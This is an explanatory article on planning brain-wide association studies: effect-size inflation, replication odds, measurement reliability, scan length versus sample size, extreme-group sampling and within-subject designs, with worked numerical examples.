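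Other statisticians doubt that these calculations are very useful for individual studies. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a minimum worth caring about, and report either the smallest effect that could have been significant or an estimate corrected for selection. It also warns that a skeptic can make any study look bad by assuming a smaller true effect. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says that he would not typically use these tools himself because he prefers not to summarize data by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes a later comment in which Gelman describes their value as rhetorical. This surprised Lakens because the 2014 article recommends such calculations both before and after data collection.

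The skeptic's freedom to choose the assumed effect size is a weakness in fields where nobody knows how large effects are. It matters less for brain-wide associations, where samples of thousands have narrowed the plausible range. The exaggeration ratio can't be used to correct an individual published result because it is an average over all significant results. For example, dividing a reported correlation of 0.46 by 7.7 does not recover the true value for that study.

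### Why a stricter threshold increases inflation

Suppose a study of 1,000 people tests all 77,421 connections, of which one in ten has a true correlation of 0.06 with the phenotype and the rest have none.

At p < 0.05, any correlation above 0.062 is significant. The study finds about 3,700 of the 7,742 real associations, along with about 3,500 false ones. The real ones it finds average 0.086, which is 44% above their true strength. At p < 10⁻⁷, a correlation has to reach 0.167 to be significant. There are almost no false positives, but the study finds only two or three real associations, and they average 0.175, nearly three times their true strength.

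Chance alone rarely produces a correlation of 0.167. If the true correlation is 0.06, researchers will measure one that large only with a great deal of luck, and that luck inflates their estimate. The same inflation occurs whenever researchers keep only the largest of many estimates, including when they search a language model's internal features.

In a second sample of 1,000, each of these associations has a 0.03% chance of passing the p < 10⁻⁷ threshold again. Marek and colleagues saw the same effect when they corrected for multiple comparisons.

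Much of this effect comes from requiring findings to pass the same strict threshold in the second sample. If the second study tests only the two or three associations that passed the first time, it no longer has to correct for 77,421 comparisons. At p < 0.05, each has about a 47% chance of passing again, compared with roughly 26% for findings that passed the lenient threshold. A strict threshold is thus a reasonable way to choose which associations to follow up, as long as the follow-up uses new people and corrects only for the tests it makes. The correlations will still shrink from 0.175 to about 0.06, and a researcher who doesn't expect this will make the second study too small.

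### The chance that two studies both succeed

Power describes a single study, so the chance that two laboratories independently running the same study both get a significant result is the power squared. That is 64% when each study has 80% power, and less than a quarter when each has 47%. For an 80% chance that both succeed, each needs about 89% power. At r = 0.06 and p < 0.05, that means about 2,860 people in each study, instead of the 2,180 needed for 80% power.

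Before either result is known, the chance that two studies with equal power both detect a real association is the square of that power. Once the first study has succeeded, the chance that the second succeeds is the second study's power. Marek and colleagues state that replication rates follow the square of power, but their methods section counts replications only among associations that were already significant in the first sample. For any one real association, that rate should equal power. For a whole set of significant findings, the rate is an average over false positives and real associations of different strengths, so it need not equal power or its square.

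### How selective publication misleads the next study

Suppose again that 1,000 laboratories each scan 25 people and the true correlation is 0.06. The average of all 1,000 results would be close to 0.06, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If journals publish only the 59 significant results, the average published correlation is about 0.27. If they also reject the 12 with an unexpected sign, it is about 0.46. A meta-analysis of the published studies would repeat this overestimate and make it look very precise.

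If the next laboratory uses r = 0.46 from this literature to plan its own study, the formula gives 35 people for 80% power. The real power with 35 people is about 6%, so the new study will probably fail or produce another inflated result. Even if the laboratory uses the weakest significant correlation that a study of 25 people can produce, it will plan for fewer than 50 people. Marek and colleagues describe the same cycle in brain imaging, where bias toward significant results keeps null findings unpublished and researchers use the inflated values in later power calculations and meta-analyses.

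The same problem can affect replications. Vu (2023) shows that replication rates can be expected to fall below their intended target because of how researchers commonly set the power of replication studies. A failed replication is therefore weaker evidence against the original finding than its planned power suggests, especially if its sample size was based on the original estimate.

Selective publication also leaves readers with a higher share of false findings. *Power failure* explains that low power makes a significant result less likely to reflect a real effect. If one in ten tested connections has a true correlation of 0.06, about 12% of significant results in studies of 25 people come from real associations, compared with 64% in studies of 2,180 people. The 12% includes results with the wrong sign. These percentages depend on the assumed one in ten, and nobody knows the true proportion.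 The statistics blog Replication Index notes that *Power failure* likewise illustrated what low power would imply in various scenarios but did not estimate the actual rate of false positives.

Larger samples and publishing every result both reduce the damage. Spisak and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before seeing the data, and registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. They also worry that requiring larger samples than a question needs would discourage new tasks and measures, because existing studies with more than 1,000 people have mostly used well-tested ones. They favor searching widely in smaller studies and following up promising findings in larger ones. This can work if researchers also publish the small studies' failures and don't use those studies' significant correlations to decide how large the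 follow-up should be.

### Choosing a target effect

The choice of r matters more than anything else in the formula, and a hopeful choice can make almost any sample look sufficient. The planner can start with estimates from a large dataset that measured a similar phenotype with a similar kind of scan. For a single connection and a cognitive test, the ABCD results suggest an r of about 0.06 for one of the stronger associations and 0.16 as an optimistic upper limit. The planner should use lower values for symptom scores. These values are correlations between imperfect measurements, as the formula requires, so the planner should not adjust them upward to correct for measurement error.

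Typical effect sizes in psychology are a poor guide to what a brain-wide association study should assume. *Meaningful Associations Redux* cites a review of 125 meta-analyses in psychology and psychiatry in which most correlations were between 0.15 and 0.3. It also cites an analysis of UK Biobank in which even the strongest associations between brain imaging and health explained only about 1% of the variance (r = 0.1). A researcher who assumes a correlation of 0.2 will recruit 194 people. If the true correlation is 0.06, that study has 13% power.

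How the large study selected its estimate also matters, because the strongest of thousands of correlations is partly luck even in a big sample. A value measured in new participants is better than one from the sample that first revealed it. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* analyzed 63 studies with 52,979 participants and found that, at typical sample sizes, studies planned with uncorrected effects detect roughly half as many effects as expected. It offers benchmarks corrected for this inflation and suggests planning for a target number of detected effects as well as for power. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, which also draws on 63 studies and 52,979 participants, reports that differences between people are very small in most brain areas. They are below 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 when comparing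 two equal groups. Even some of the strongest local effects required more than 500 people to detect with 80% power after correction for multiple tests.

Where no corrected estimate exists, researchers can test their own on people left out of the original estimate. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* did this for each association, using body mass index as an example. The apparently large effects in small samples failed the test. Several hundred people were enough to estimate an association accurately only if the underlying effect was large enough.

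Planning for a range of correlations is safer than planning for a single value. The ABCD correlation of 0.16, measured in 1,964 children, has a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of about 0.117. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 takes 305 people, but detecting one of 0.117 takes about 575. If adjusting for family background lowers a correlation from 0.06 to 0.046, in line with the average drop among the strongest ABCD associations, the number of people needed at p < 0.05 rises from 2,180 to about 3,710.

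Some researchers prefer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would be useful. Someone looking for a clinical biomarker might not care about any correlation below 0.3, and 85 people would give 80% power to detect one that strong. Gelman and Carlin object that such a calculation is unrealistic if the true effect is probably much smaller. Their objection matters less if the study finds a correlation near zero, because researchers can then reasonably conclude that the useful biomarker isn't there. But with 85 people, only correlations above about 0.21 are significant, so a positive result could easily overstate a much weaker correlation and would need a larger replication before anyone relied on it.

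A researcher who already has the data can rearrange the formula to calculate the weakest correlation that the sample can detect with 80% power. This is about 0.28 for 100 people and about 0.09 for 1,000. If large studies have found only weaker correlations for that kind of phenotype, Gelman and Carlin recommend either running a preregistered replication or publishing the design calculation alongside the result, so that readers can see how little the sample could establish.

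## How reliable the measurements are and how long to scan

Researchers also need fewer people if they measure each person with less random error. The r in the sample-size formula is a correlation between measured scores, and random error makes it weaker than the correlation between the traits themselves. How much weaker depends on reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error.

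### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose that each score is a person's true value plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences between people. The errors spread the scores out but don't make the brain measure and the phenotype vary together any more than before. Since r compares how much two measures vary together with how much each varies on its own, it goes down:

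observed r = true r × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the phenotype)

Vul and colleagues used this formula to argue that many published brain correlations were too high to believe. Researchers can also use it in reverse to estimate how strong an observed correlation would be with perfect measures.

Marek and colleagues put the reliability of resting connectivity at 0.39 in UK Biobank (6-minute scans), 0.48 in the ABCD Study (20 minutes) and 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project (60 minutes). Reliability was higher in the projects with longer scans, but the projects also differ in scanners and in the age of the participants. The NIH Toolbox, the cognitive test, had a reliability of 0.90.

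An observed correlation of 0.06 in the ABCD data therefore implies a true correlation of 0.06 / √(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.09. With perfect measures, detecting it at p < 0.05 with 80% power would take about 940 people instead of 2,180. The table uses the same true correlation with other combinations of reliabilities.

| Measurements | Reliability of connectivity | Reliability of phenotype | Observed r | People needed |
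|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scan and perfect test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 940 |
| Perfect scan, good test | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.087 | 1,040 |
| Human Connectome Project scan, good test | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.077 | 1,320 |
| ABCD scan, good test | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.060 | 2,180 |
| UK Biobank scan, good test | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 2,680 |
| ABCD scan, mediocre test | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 3,270 |
| ABCD scan, poor test | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.035 | 6,330 |

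The number of people needed is roughly proportional to one divided by the product of the reliabilities of the brain connectivity measurement and the cognitive test. With a good cognitive test, most of the extra people needed in the ABCD Study because of measurement error are due to the scans. Perfectly reliable connectivity measurements would reduce the number needed by about 1,140, while a perfectly reliable test would reduce it by only about 220.

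Better measurement will not turn these into strong correlations. With perfect measurement, the largest association that replicated in the 2022 study would rise from 0.16 to only about 0.24, assuming its measures had typical reliability. Cortical thickness and the symptom questionnaire have reliabilities of at least 0.96 and 0.94, so perfect measurement would increase the observed correlation between them by only about 5%.

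Correcting a correlation for unreliability also doesn't make it more certain. If a study of 25 people reports an inflated correlation of 0.46, correcting it with the ABCD reliabilities gives 0.70, which is further from the true value, and widens the confidence interval by the same factor. The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If restless children move more in the scanner and do worse on the test, the shared error can create a correlation instead of weakening one.

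### Tasks that barely separate people

Many BWAS use laboratory tasks as phenotypes. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why a task that works well in experiments can be a poor measure of differences between people. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink color of a word and are slower when the word "red" appears in blue. Every laboratory in one large replication project found this effect. But an effect can be this consistent because it is similar in everyone, and then the task can't rank people well.

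A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Suppose mismatched words slow people by an average of 100 milliseconds. The true slowing varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, measurement error has a standard deviation of 30, and nothing changes systematically between sessions. With 25 participants, the average effect is about 14 standard errors from zero, so practically every experiment will detect it, but the ICC is only 400 / (400 + 900), or 0.31. If the true standard deviation were 60 instead, the task would be better at distinguishing people, with an ICC of 0.80, but less sensitive to the average effect, which would be about seven standard errors from zero.

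Hedge and colleagues measured the retest reliability of seven such tasks by having students repeat them after three weeks. The Stroop effect is a typical case of the problem. It is easy to demonstrate even in small samples, but its retest reliability is often low, according to *Reliability and statistical power*.

Repeating a measurement helps because the errors partly cancel. In the example above, averaging four measurements would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the reliability from 0.31 to 0.64. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* analyzed a battery of tasks that more than 250 people completed over several days and found that reliability improved with the number of trials. Some tasks, however, may need more than one session to capture a stable trait. Redesigning the task can also raise reliability. In five experiments, *Calibration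 of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* modified Stroop-type tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per task.

### What noisy phenotypes do to predictions

The same problem affects models that combine many connections to predict a phenotype. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added gradually increasing amounts of random noise to some of the most reliable phenotypes in a Human Connectome Project study of aging. They then tried to predict the noisier scores from resting connectivity in people the model had not been trained on.

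With about 550 adults and the original scores, the model accounted for 23% of the variance in total cognitive ability, 22% in crystallized ability and 19% in grip strength. When the scores' reliability dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.6, these shares fell to 12%, 10% and 10%. The squared correlation is proportional to reliability, so the attenuation formula predicts a loss of only a third. The rest of the loss is probably because the model is also trained on noisy scores.

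Noise also made the results erratic. At a reliability of 0.46, the best predictions of grip strength explained 12% of the variance, while the worst were slightly less accurate than guessing the average for everyone. This spread came only from differences in the random errors the computer had added. Two laboratories with equally noisy tests could easily disagree about whether the brain predicts grip strength.

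Reliabilities of about 0.6 are common. Gell and colleagues estimated a median of 0.63 for 36 measures in the Human Connectome Project and 0.54 for 17 measures in UK Biobank. None of the UK Biobank measures, and none of 25 measures in the ABCD Study, was clearly above 0.8. The time between tests was about two and a half years in UK Biobank and nearly two years in the ABCD Study, so some of the disagreement may reflect real change. But reliabilities in large datasets were generally lower than test developers had reported. The reliability of 0.90 that the 2022 study used for the NIH Toolbox may therefore be too high. Apart from the total scores for cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms, the phenotypes in that study had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.82.

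More people can compensate for noise, but sometimes many more are needed. In UK Biobank, age was predicted about as accurately from 652 people with a reliability of 0.81 as from the full sample of 5,000 with a reliability of 0.49. Age is an unusually favorable example because it is strongly related to the brain. For phenotypes with weaker links to the brain, the more reliable sample had to be at least half the size of the noisier one. Gell and colleagues warn against using high-quality measurement as an excuse for small samples.

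Researchers planning a study therefore have reason to work out the cost of a second testing session or a longer questionnaire before adding participants, provided that the phenotype is related to the brain measure at all.

### Trading people for minutes of scanning

Longer scans are the most direct way to make measurements of functional connectivity more reliable, but they use money that could pay for more participants. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*. Their coauthors included Marek and several others from the 2022 study.

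The researchers calculated each person's connectivity between 419 brain regions from the first two minutes of the scan, then the first four, and so on. For each scan length, they trained a model on different numbers of people and tested it on people left out of the training (cross-validation). They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

In the Human Connectome Project, a model trained on 200 people with 14 minutes of scanning each predicted general cognitive ability with an accuracy of 0.33. Accuracy rose to 0.45 with 700 people and the same scan length. It rose only to 0.40 with 200 people scanned for 58 minutes each, although this took more scanning time in total.

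For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy depended mainly on total scanning time (the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person), so people and minutes were nearly interchangeable. Each doubling of the total raised accuracy by about the same amount. This rule accounted for 88% to 89% of the variation in accuracy across 36 phenotypes from the two main datasets. Beyond 20 to 30 minutes per person, adding minutes improved accuracy less than adding people did.

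To explain the pattern, *Longer scans boost prediction* derives a formula, which is complete in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*:

accuracy ≈ K₀ × √(1 / (1 + K₁/N + K₂/(N × T)))

N is the number of people in the training sample and T is the scan length in minutes. K₀ is the highest accuracy the model can approach for that phenotype. The other two constants determine how much accuracy is lost to too few people and to noisy scans.

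The two error terms have different sources. A prediction starts from the average score, whose uncertainty shrinks with 1/N. The model then adjusts this average for each person by multiplying their connectivity values by learned weights. Uncertainty in the weights shrinks with 1/N and uncertainty in connectivity shrinks with 1/T, so their combined contribution shrinks with 1/(N × T). Adding people therefore reduces both terms, while scanning each person for longer reduces only the 1/(N × T) term.

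Solving for the constants with the three accuracies from the Human Connectome Project gives rough values of 0.56 for K₀, 130 for K₁ and 3,300 for K₂. These values imply that with 200 people and 14 minutes of scanning each, the error from noisy scans is nearly twice the error from having too few people. The two errors become equal at about 26 minutes, give or take several minutes because the published accuracies are rounded. A sample of 200 can't exceed an accuracy of about 0.43 however long the scans are, while a sample of 700 does better than that with 14 minutes.

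Ooi and colleagues also held total scan time at 6,000 minutes and varied the number of people it was divided among. Accuracy fell steadily as the sample shrank from 600 people scanned for 10 minutes each to 100 people scanned for about 60, though only the samples of 120 and 100 were significantly worse than the sample of 600. The rough constants give accuracies of 0.42 for 600 people at 10 minutes, 0.39 for 300 at 20 and 0.33 for 100 at 60. Even below 20 minutes, a researcher who could get twice the people or twice the minutes for the same price would do better with twice the people.

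Noise in a new person's scan should weaken the prediction for that person no matter how many people the model learned from. The formula does not account for this, and with an unlimited number of people it gives the same maximum accuracy for two-minute scans as for hour-long ones. It also assumes that any five minutes of the scan are as informative as any other five. For one measure of aggression, accuracy rose consistently with more people but hardly with more minutes. Shuffling the order of the scan segments improved the formula's fit, which suggests that changes during the session, such as drowsiness, affect what the scan can predict.

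### What the extra minutes cost

A participant costs money before the scan even begins, for recruitment, cognitive testing and other measurements. Ooi and colleagues calculate the total as:

cost = N × (T/60 × price per hour of scanning + overhead per person)

If scanning costs $500 an hour and overhead is $500 per person, each participant costs $583 with a 10-minute scan and $750 with a 30-minute scan. A budget of $1 million pays for about 1,714 people at 10 minutes or 1,333 at 30 minutes. The 30-minute option includes 22% fewer people but provides more than twice the total scanning time. Ooi and colleagues estimate that the best scan length for this budget is 34.5 minutes. If each person also had a PET scan, which could raise the overhead to $5,000, the best length would be 159 minutes.

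To give more general advice, they fitted the formula to 76 phenotypes in nine datasets. These came from only six groups of people, because three of the datasets were scans of ABCD children doing tasks.

| Dataset | People analyzed | Longest scan used |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD Study, at rest | 2,565 children | 20 minutes |
| ABCD Study, three tasks | 2,262 children | 10 to 12 minutes per task |
| Human Connectome Project | 792 young adults | 58 minutes |
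| Singapore study of aging (SINGER) | 642 older adults | 10 minutes |
| Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative | 586 older adults | 9 minutes |
| Major depression dataset | 287 patients | 23 minutes |
| Transdiagnostic Connectome Project | 194 people | 26 minutes |

They combined these nine datasets with two scanning prices ($500 and $1,000 an hour), two overheads ($500 and $1,000) and three accuracy targets, giving 108 scenarios. The cheapest scan length was at least 20 minutes in 85% of them. On average, 30-minute scans were cheapest (95% interval 25 to 40 minutes), costing 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. Scanning for too long is safer than scanning too briefly, since even 50-minute scans cost 18% less than 10-minute ones.

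The best scan length varied widely around the average. It was 60 minutes for ABCD children at rest and 20 minutes for the Alzheimer's and transdiagnostic datasets. It was 25 minutes during a working-memory task, which may bring out relevant differences more quickly than rest does. Studies of connections with regions below the cortex, where the signal is weaker, needed scans about twice as long as studies of the whole brain.

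Several of these values are extrapolated from shorter scans. The 60 minutes for ABCD children comes from scans of at most 20 minutes, and the 25 minutes for the memory task from scans of less than 10. Only the Human Connectome Project had scans longer than 30 minutes in a large enough sample, so the evidence that 10 minutes is too short is much stronger than the evidence for any particular length above 30.

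The calculation also concerns predictions from the whole brain. When Ooi and colleagues instead checked how well the pattern of associations agreed between two halves of a sample, adding people began to help more than lengthening scans after only 10 minutes. They still recommend planning for prediction accuracy, because a scanner fault can produce a pattern that is perfectly reliable but unrelated to the brain.

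The attenuation formula gives a rough comparison of long and short scans for a single connection. If hour-long scans raised reliability from 0.48 to 0.79, a study would need 1,320 people instead of 2,180. At $500 per hour of scanning and $500 per person in overhead, the smaller study would cost $1.32 million, against $1.45 million for the larger study with 20-minute scans. At $1,000 per hour, the larger study would be cheaper, at $1.82 million against $1.98 million. This comparison favors long scans because it attributes the whole difference in reliability between the two projects to scan length.

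### Eighty percent of what?

Ooi and colleagues estimate that, with 30-minute scans, a study needs about 900 people to reach 80% of the maximum accuracy and about 2,500 to reach 90%, averaged over the 76 phenotypes. Even 900 is far more than most studies have had, so longer scans don't make a sample of 25 large enough.

The maximum, K₀, is the accuracy that the formula predicts for a given phenotype with unlimited data, and it can be low. For cognitive ability in the Human Connectome Project, the maximum is a correlation of roughly 0.56, so 80% of it is about 0.45, which accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. If a symptom score had a maximum of 0.15, 80% of it would be 0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variance. A study that reached that 80% would still be useless for predicting an individual's symptoms.

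The maximum, K₀, also depends on how well researchers measure the phenotype. A noisy questionnaire lowers K₀, so a study can reach 90% of it and still predict badly. The Computational Brain Imaging Group's online *Ooi2025 Optimal Scan Time Calculator* (2024) gives the percentage of K₀ reached at any sample size and scan length. Researchers who use it for planning need a separate estimate of K₀ for their own phenotype.

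Of the 96 phenotypes in the two main datasets, Ooi and colleagues excluded those that no model predicted with an accuracy above 0.1, and 36 of the rest followed the expected pattern. The exclusion is reasonable, since nobody can study how accuracy grows where there is almost none. The figures of 900 and 2,500 therefore apply to phenotypes that connectivity can predict at least a little, and a researcher starting on a new phenotype doesn't know whether it is one of them.

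### Commentaries on longer scans

In 2026 the journal *Aperture Neuro* published several commentaries on this work. All were favorable, but they questioned how far its advice should reach.

Behler and Breakspear (2026), in *From associations and predictions to perturbations and mechanisms*, worry that smaller samples will include even fewer people from minorities, whom brain imaging already underrepresents. A model could then predict well in the group it was trained on and fail in others. Ooi and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested scanning people from hard-to-recruit groups for longer. That would improve the data on each person, but Bijsterbosch (2026), in *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies*, doubts that it can replace recruiting more people from these groups. If people within such a group differ widely, long scans of a few of them will miss much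 of that variety.

Behler and Breakspear also write that the 30-minute recommendation comes mainly from young cohorts, and that older people may find it painful to lie still for that long. The first point is only partly right, because two of the six groups consisted of older adults. But those groups were scanned for at most 10 minutes, so they provide no evidence about how older people cope with 30. The analysis also included only people whose data had passed quality checks. Researchers can enter the share of participants they expect to lose and a maximum session length in the online calculator, but they have to estimate both from experience with similar participants.

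Another of their points rests on a misreading of Ooi and colleagues. They list better phenotypes among the ways to strengthen a BWAS, but add that Ooi and colleagues' results suggest these matter less. Ooi and colleagues found that a phenotype's reliability had no obvious relationship with the best scan length, but they state that reliability directly affects accuracy, which agrees with Gell and colleagues' results.

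McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes the improvement in precision but doubts that average connectivity is the right thing to measure. A long scan averages over changing brain states, and two people can have similar averages even if their brains move between those states differently. Behler and Breakspear also point out that even a very accurate prediction doesn't show whether a connection causes a trait, results from it or compensates for something else. Researchers can't answer these questions with longer scans alone, and Ooi and colleagues did not set out to answer them.

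The most serious practical objection is that longer scans may not improve predictions in new datasets. Bijsterbosch cites work by Rosenblatt and colleagues in which longer scans improved predictions within the original dataset but not in external ones. Ooi and colleagues tested every model on people from the same dataset as its training sample, and acknowledge that they did not examine prediction across datasets. The savings they report are therefore for accuracy within one dataset, and 30-minute scans may not make it cheaper to build a model that works in other hospitals.

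## Choosing participants and designs that give larger effects

Researchers can also strengthen a correlation by choosing whom to scan, because r depends partly on how widely the participants differ in the phenotype. Height and weight, for instance, would correlate only weakly among people of nearly the same height. If a sample includes more people with very high and very low scores, the same biological relationship produces a larger r, and the study needs fewer scans.

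### Scanning only the extremes

Suppose a connection has a true correlation of 0.06 with a test score. Researchers give the test to a large group and scan only people whose scores are more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction. If scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of people qualify. The correlation among them is:

r in the sample = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores in the sample divided by that in the population, which is 1.59 for this cutoff. The brain measure still changes by 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the score, but the scores vary more, so they account for a larger share of the variance in the brain measure. The correlation rises to about 0.095, and a study with 80% power at p < 0.05 needs about 870 people instead of 2,180. The researchers have to test about 2,730 people to find those 870.

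| Who goes into the scanner | r in the sample | People scanned | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.060 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| More than 0.5 standard deviations from average | 0.075 | 1,390 | 2,250 |
| More than 1 | 0.095 | 870 | 2,730 |
| More than 1.5 | 0.118 | 560 | 4,200 |
| More than 2 | 0.143 | 380 | 8,430 |

Since everyone takes the test in either design, the one-standard-deviation cutoff adds about 550 tests and saves about 1,310 scans. This design is cheaper unless a test costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a scan. Raising the cutoff from one standard deviation to two saves another 480 scans but requires 5,700 more tests, which saves money only if scans cost at least 12 times as much as tests.

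The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it at every score, and that researchers analyze the same scores they used to select people. Symptom scores often don't follow a bell curve. Most people in the general population have few symptoms, so their scores bunch near the minimum and researchers can oversample only the upper extreme.

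The correlation of 0.095 applies only to the selected sample, where the score accounts for 0.9% of the variance in the brain measure. In the population, the score still accounts for 0.36%. Predictions of scores from the brain measure are even further off. On a test with a standard deviation of 15, people one standard deviation above average on the brain measure score about 0.9 points above average in the population, but the line fitted to the selected sample would put them about 2.3 points above.

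Researchers can recover the population value if they also scan some people from the middle of the range and give them more weight in the analysis to make up for their lower chance of selection. If they scan nobody from the middle, weighting can't make up for their absence, and researchers have to assume that the relationship is a straight line.

The savings are more impressive when the true correlation is stronger. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* (de Haas, 2018) simulated studies with a true correlation of 0.3. Scanning the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers out of 180 gave more than 85% power, about the same as scanning 100 people at random. At German prices, testing the extra 150 people would cost €1,200, while testing and scanning 70 more would cost €22,680, not counting staff. But few brain-wide associations are close to 0.3. At r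 = 0.06, a researcher who scanned one in six of the people tested would still need about 620 scans.

De Haas agrees that the method inflates estimates of effect size and recommends it for detecting associations, not for measuring them. The method also adds little power to a very small study. With 25 people from beyond one standard deviation of the mean, power at r = 0.06 is about 7%, compared with 6% for a random sample.

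### What wider samples gained in real data

Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, examined how much the choice of participants matters. They pooled 63 datasets with 77,695 scans of 60,900 people without cognitive impairment, and related brain volume and cortical thickness to age and sex.

Because the datasets required different statistical models, Kang and colleagues used a common measure called the robust effect size index (RESI):

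RESI = √((T² − m) / N)

T² is the test statistic, m is the number of parameters tested, and N is the number of participants. For a single slope, T is the slope's distance from zero in standard errors. Subtracting m removes the average contribution of chance. If the result is negative, the index is zero. For example, a slope five standard errors from zero in 2,500 people gives an index of about 0.1. For weak straight-line relationships, the index is almost equal to the absolute value of r. It also remains valid when some common assumptions fail, such as the assumption that two groups have equal variance.

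The index for the association between age and total volume of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, rose by about 0.1 for each one-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages. Kang and colleagues then drew samples with different age distributions from 29,031 UK Biobank scans. The index was 60% higher in samples of mostly older and younger participants than in samples of mostly middle-aged participants, and 27% higher than in samples with an even spread of ages. For an 80% chance that two studies would both detect the association, each needed fewer than 100 people if participants were mostly older and younger, and about 200 if they were mostly middle-aged.

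Age has a much stronger relationship with brain volume than most phenotypes do, so Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ABCD children with cognitive scores, psychiatric symptoms, body mass index, birth weight and handedness. Oversampling the extremes strengthened 72% of the associations, and for more than half, the index rose by a factor of at least 1.4. The comparison samples were by design concentrated in the middle of each measure's range, so the gain over ordinary recruitment may be smaller. Even a factor of 1.4 would raise a correlation of 0.06 only to 0.084, which still takes about 1,110 people to detect.

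Oversampling the extremes can hide a relationship that isn't a straight line. If connectivity is highest in people with average scores and equally low at both ends, comparing the two ends will show no difference. Kang and colleagues suggest sampling evenly across the range of scores when such a relationship is likely. People at the extremes may also differ in ways other than the trait being studied. Researchers who recruit very light and very heavy people to study body weight will include more people with eating disorders, and may mistake the effects of the disorder for those of weight.

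### When a second scan helps

Of the 63 datasets, 16 were longitudinal, meaning they included repeated scans of the same people. The average index for age and gray matter volume was 0.39 in these datasets and 0.08 in the others, after adjusting for differences in participants' ages. The datasets may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to repeated scans.

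Kang and colleagues tested this more directly in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. With 30 people, adding one follow-up scan per person raised the index by 156%, while further scans added little. Since the number of people needed falls with the square of the effect size, a study with two scans per person would need about 6.6 times fewer people and 3.3 times fewer scans than a study with one scan each.

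The second scan helps so much here because brain volume varies widely between people, and scanners measure it precisely. A small loss is hard to detect among those differences, but it is easier to detect when researchers compare scans of the same person taken a few years apart.

In the ABCD data, however, follow-up scans often weakened associations between brain structure and other phenotypes. The standard longitudinal models assume that a difference between two people means the same as a change within one person. That can be wrong. For example, children with larger vocabularies may have slightly more gray matter on average, but a child who scores lower after a bad night's sleep has not lost gray matter.

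Suppose researchers measure each child's vocabulary and gray matter volume at two visits. Children whose average vocabulary score is one standard deviation higher have 0.10 standard deviations more gray matter, but changes in a child's own score are unrelated to changes in volume. Between visits, scores correlate at 0.80 and volumes at 0.95. A common type of model fits a single slope to both the differences between children and the changes within them. That slope is an average of 0.10 and zero, with more weight on whichever is estimated more precisely. Because volume hardly changes between visits, the changes within children get about 81% of the weight, and the slope comes out at about 0.02, which describes neither relationship. The study would also need more than four times as many children to detect an association as it would with the first visit alone.

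The solution is to give each its own slope:

brain measure = age and sex effects + b₁ × (score at first visit) + b₂ × (change in score since then)

Here b₁ describes differences between children, and b₂ describes changes within them. When Kang and colleagues fitted the two separately, the between-child association returned to about the size found with one scan. The second scan therefore added little information about b₁, but it was necessary for estimating b₂.

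The standard model was much less of a problem for functional connectivity. Connectivity and test scores both vary from day to day, perhaps partly for the same reasons, such as sleep or the time of day, so changes in the two can also be related within a child.

### Effects that researchers induce

Researchers studying what changes the brain can often compare each person with themselves rather than with other people. In a drug study, each participant can have one scan after taking the drug and another after a placebo. As *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* points out, the two groups are then identical because they contain the same people.

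Suppose the response of a brain region varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 units, each measurement has a random error of 2 units, and the drug raises the response by 3 units. If researchers give the drug to one group and a placebo to another, they need about 180 people in each group for 80% power. If everyone takes both, the differences between people cancel out and about nine people are enough. Even if the drug's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 units, researchers need only about 13. The order of the two sessions should be random so that the effects of practice or familiarity with the scanner aren't mistaken for an effect of the drug.

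Researchers can also partly control the size of an induced effect by raising the dose, using a more demanding task or repeating the measurement. With brain stimulation, they can switch the current on and off many times in one person and check whether behavior follows. Because they decide when the current changes, they can show that it causes the change in behavior. Researchers can do much the same with a language model by altering one of its internal features.

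Studies of brain lesions are less controlled. Researchers rarely have measurements from before a stroke, but they can compare the abilities a patient has lost with those that remain, and the loss is often far larger than any ordinary difference between people. Marek and colleagues cite lesion studies and task fMRI as areas where brain mapping has replicated well.

Results from a few people can still be hard to generalize. If all six randomly chosen participants in a study clearly show an effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that at least 61% of the population would show it. With 20 out of 20, the figure rises to 86%.

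### A brain signature of pain

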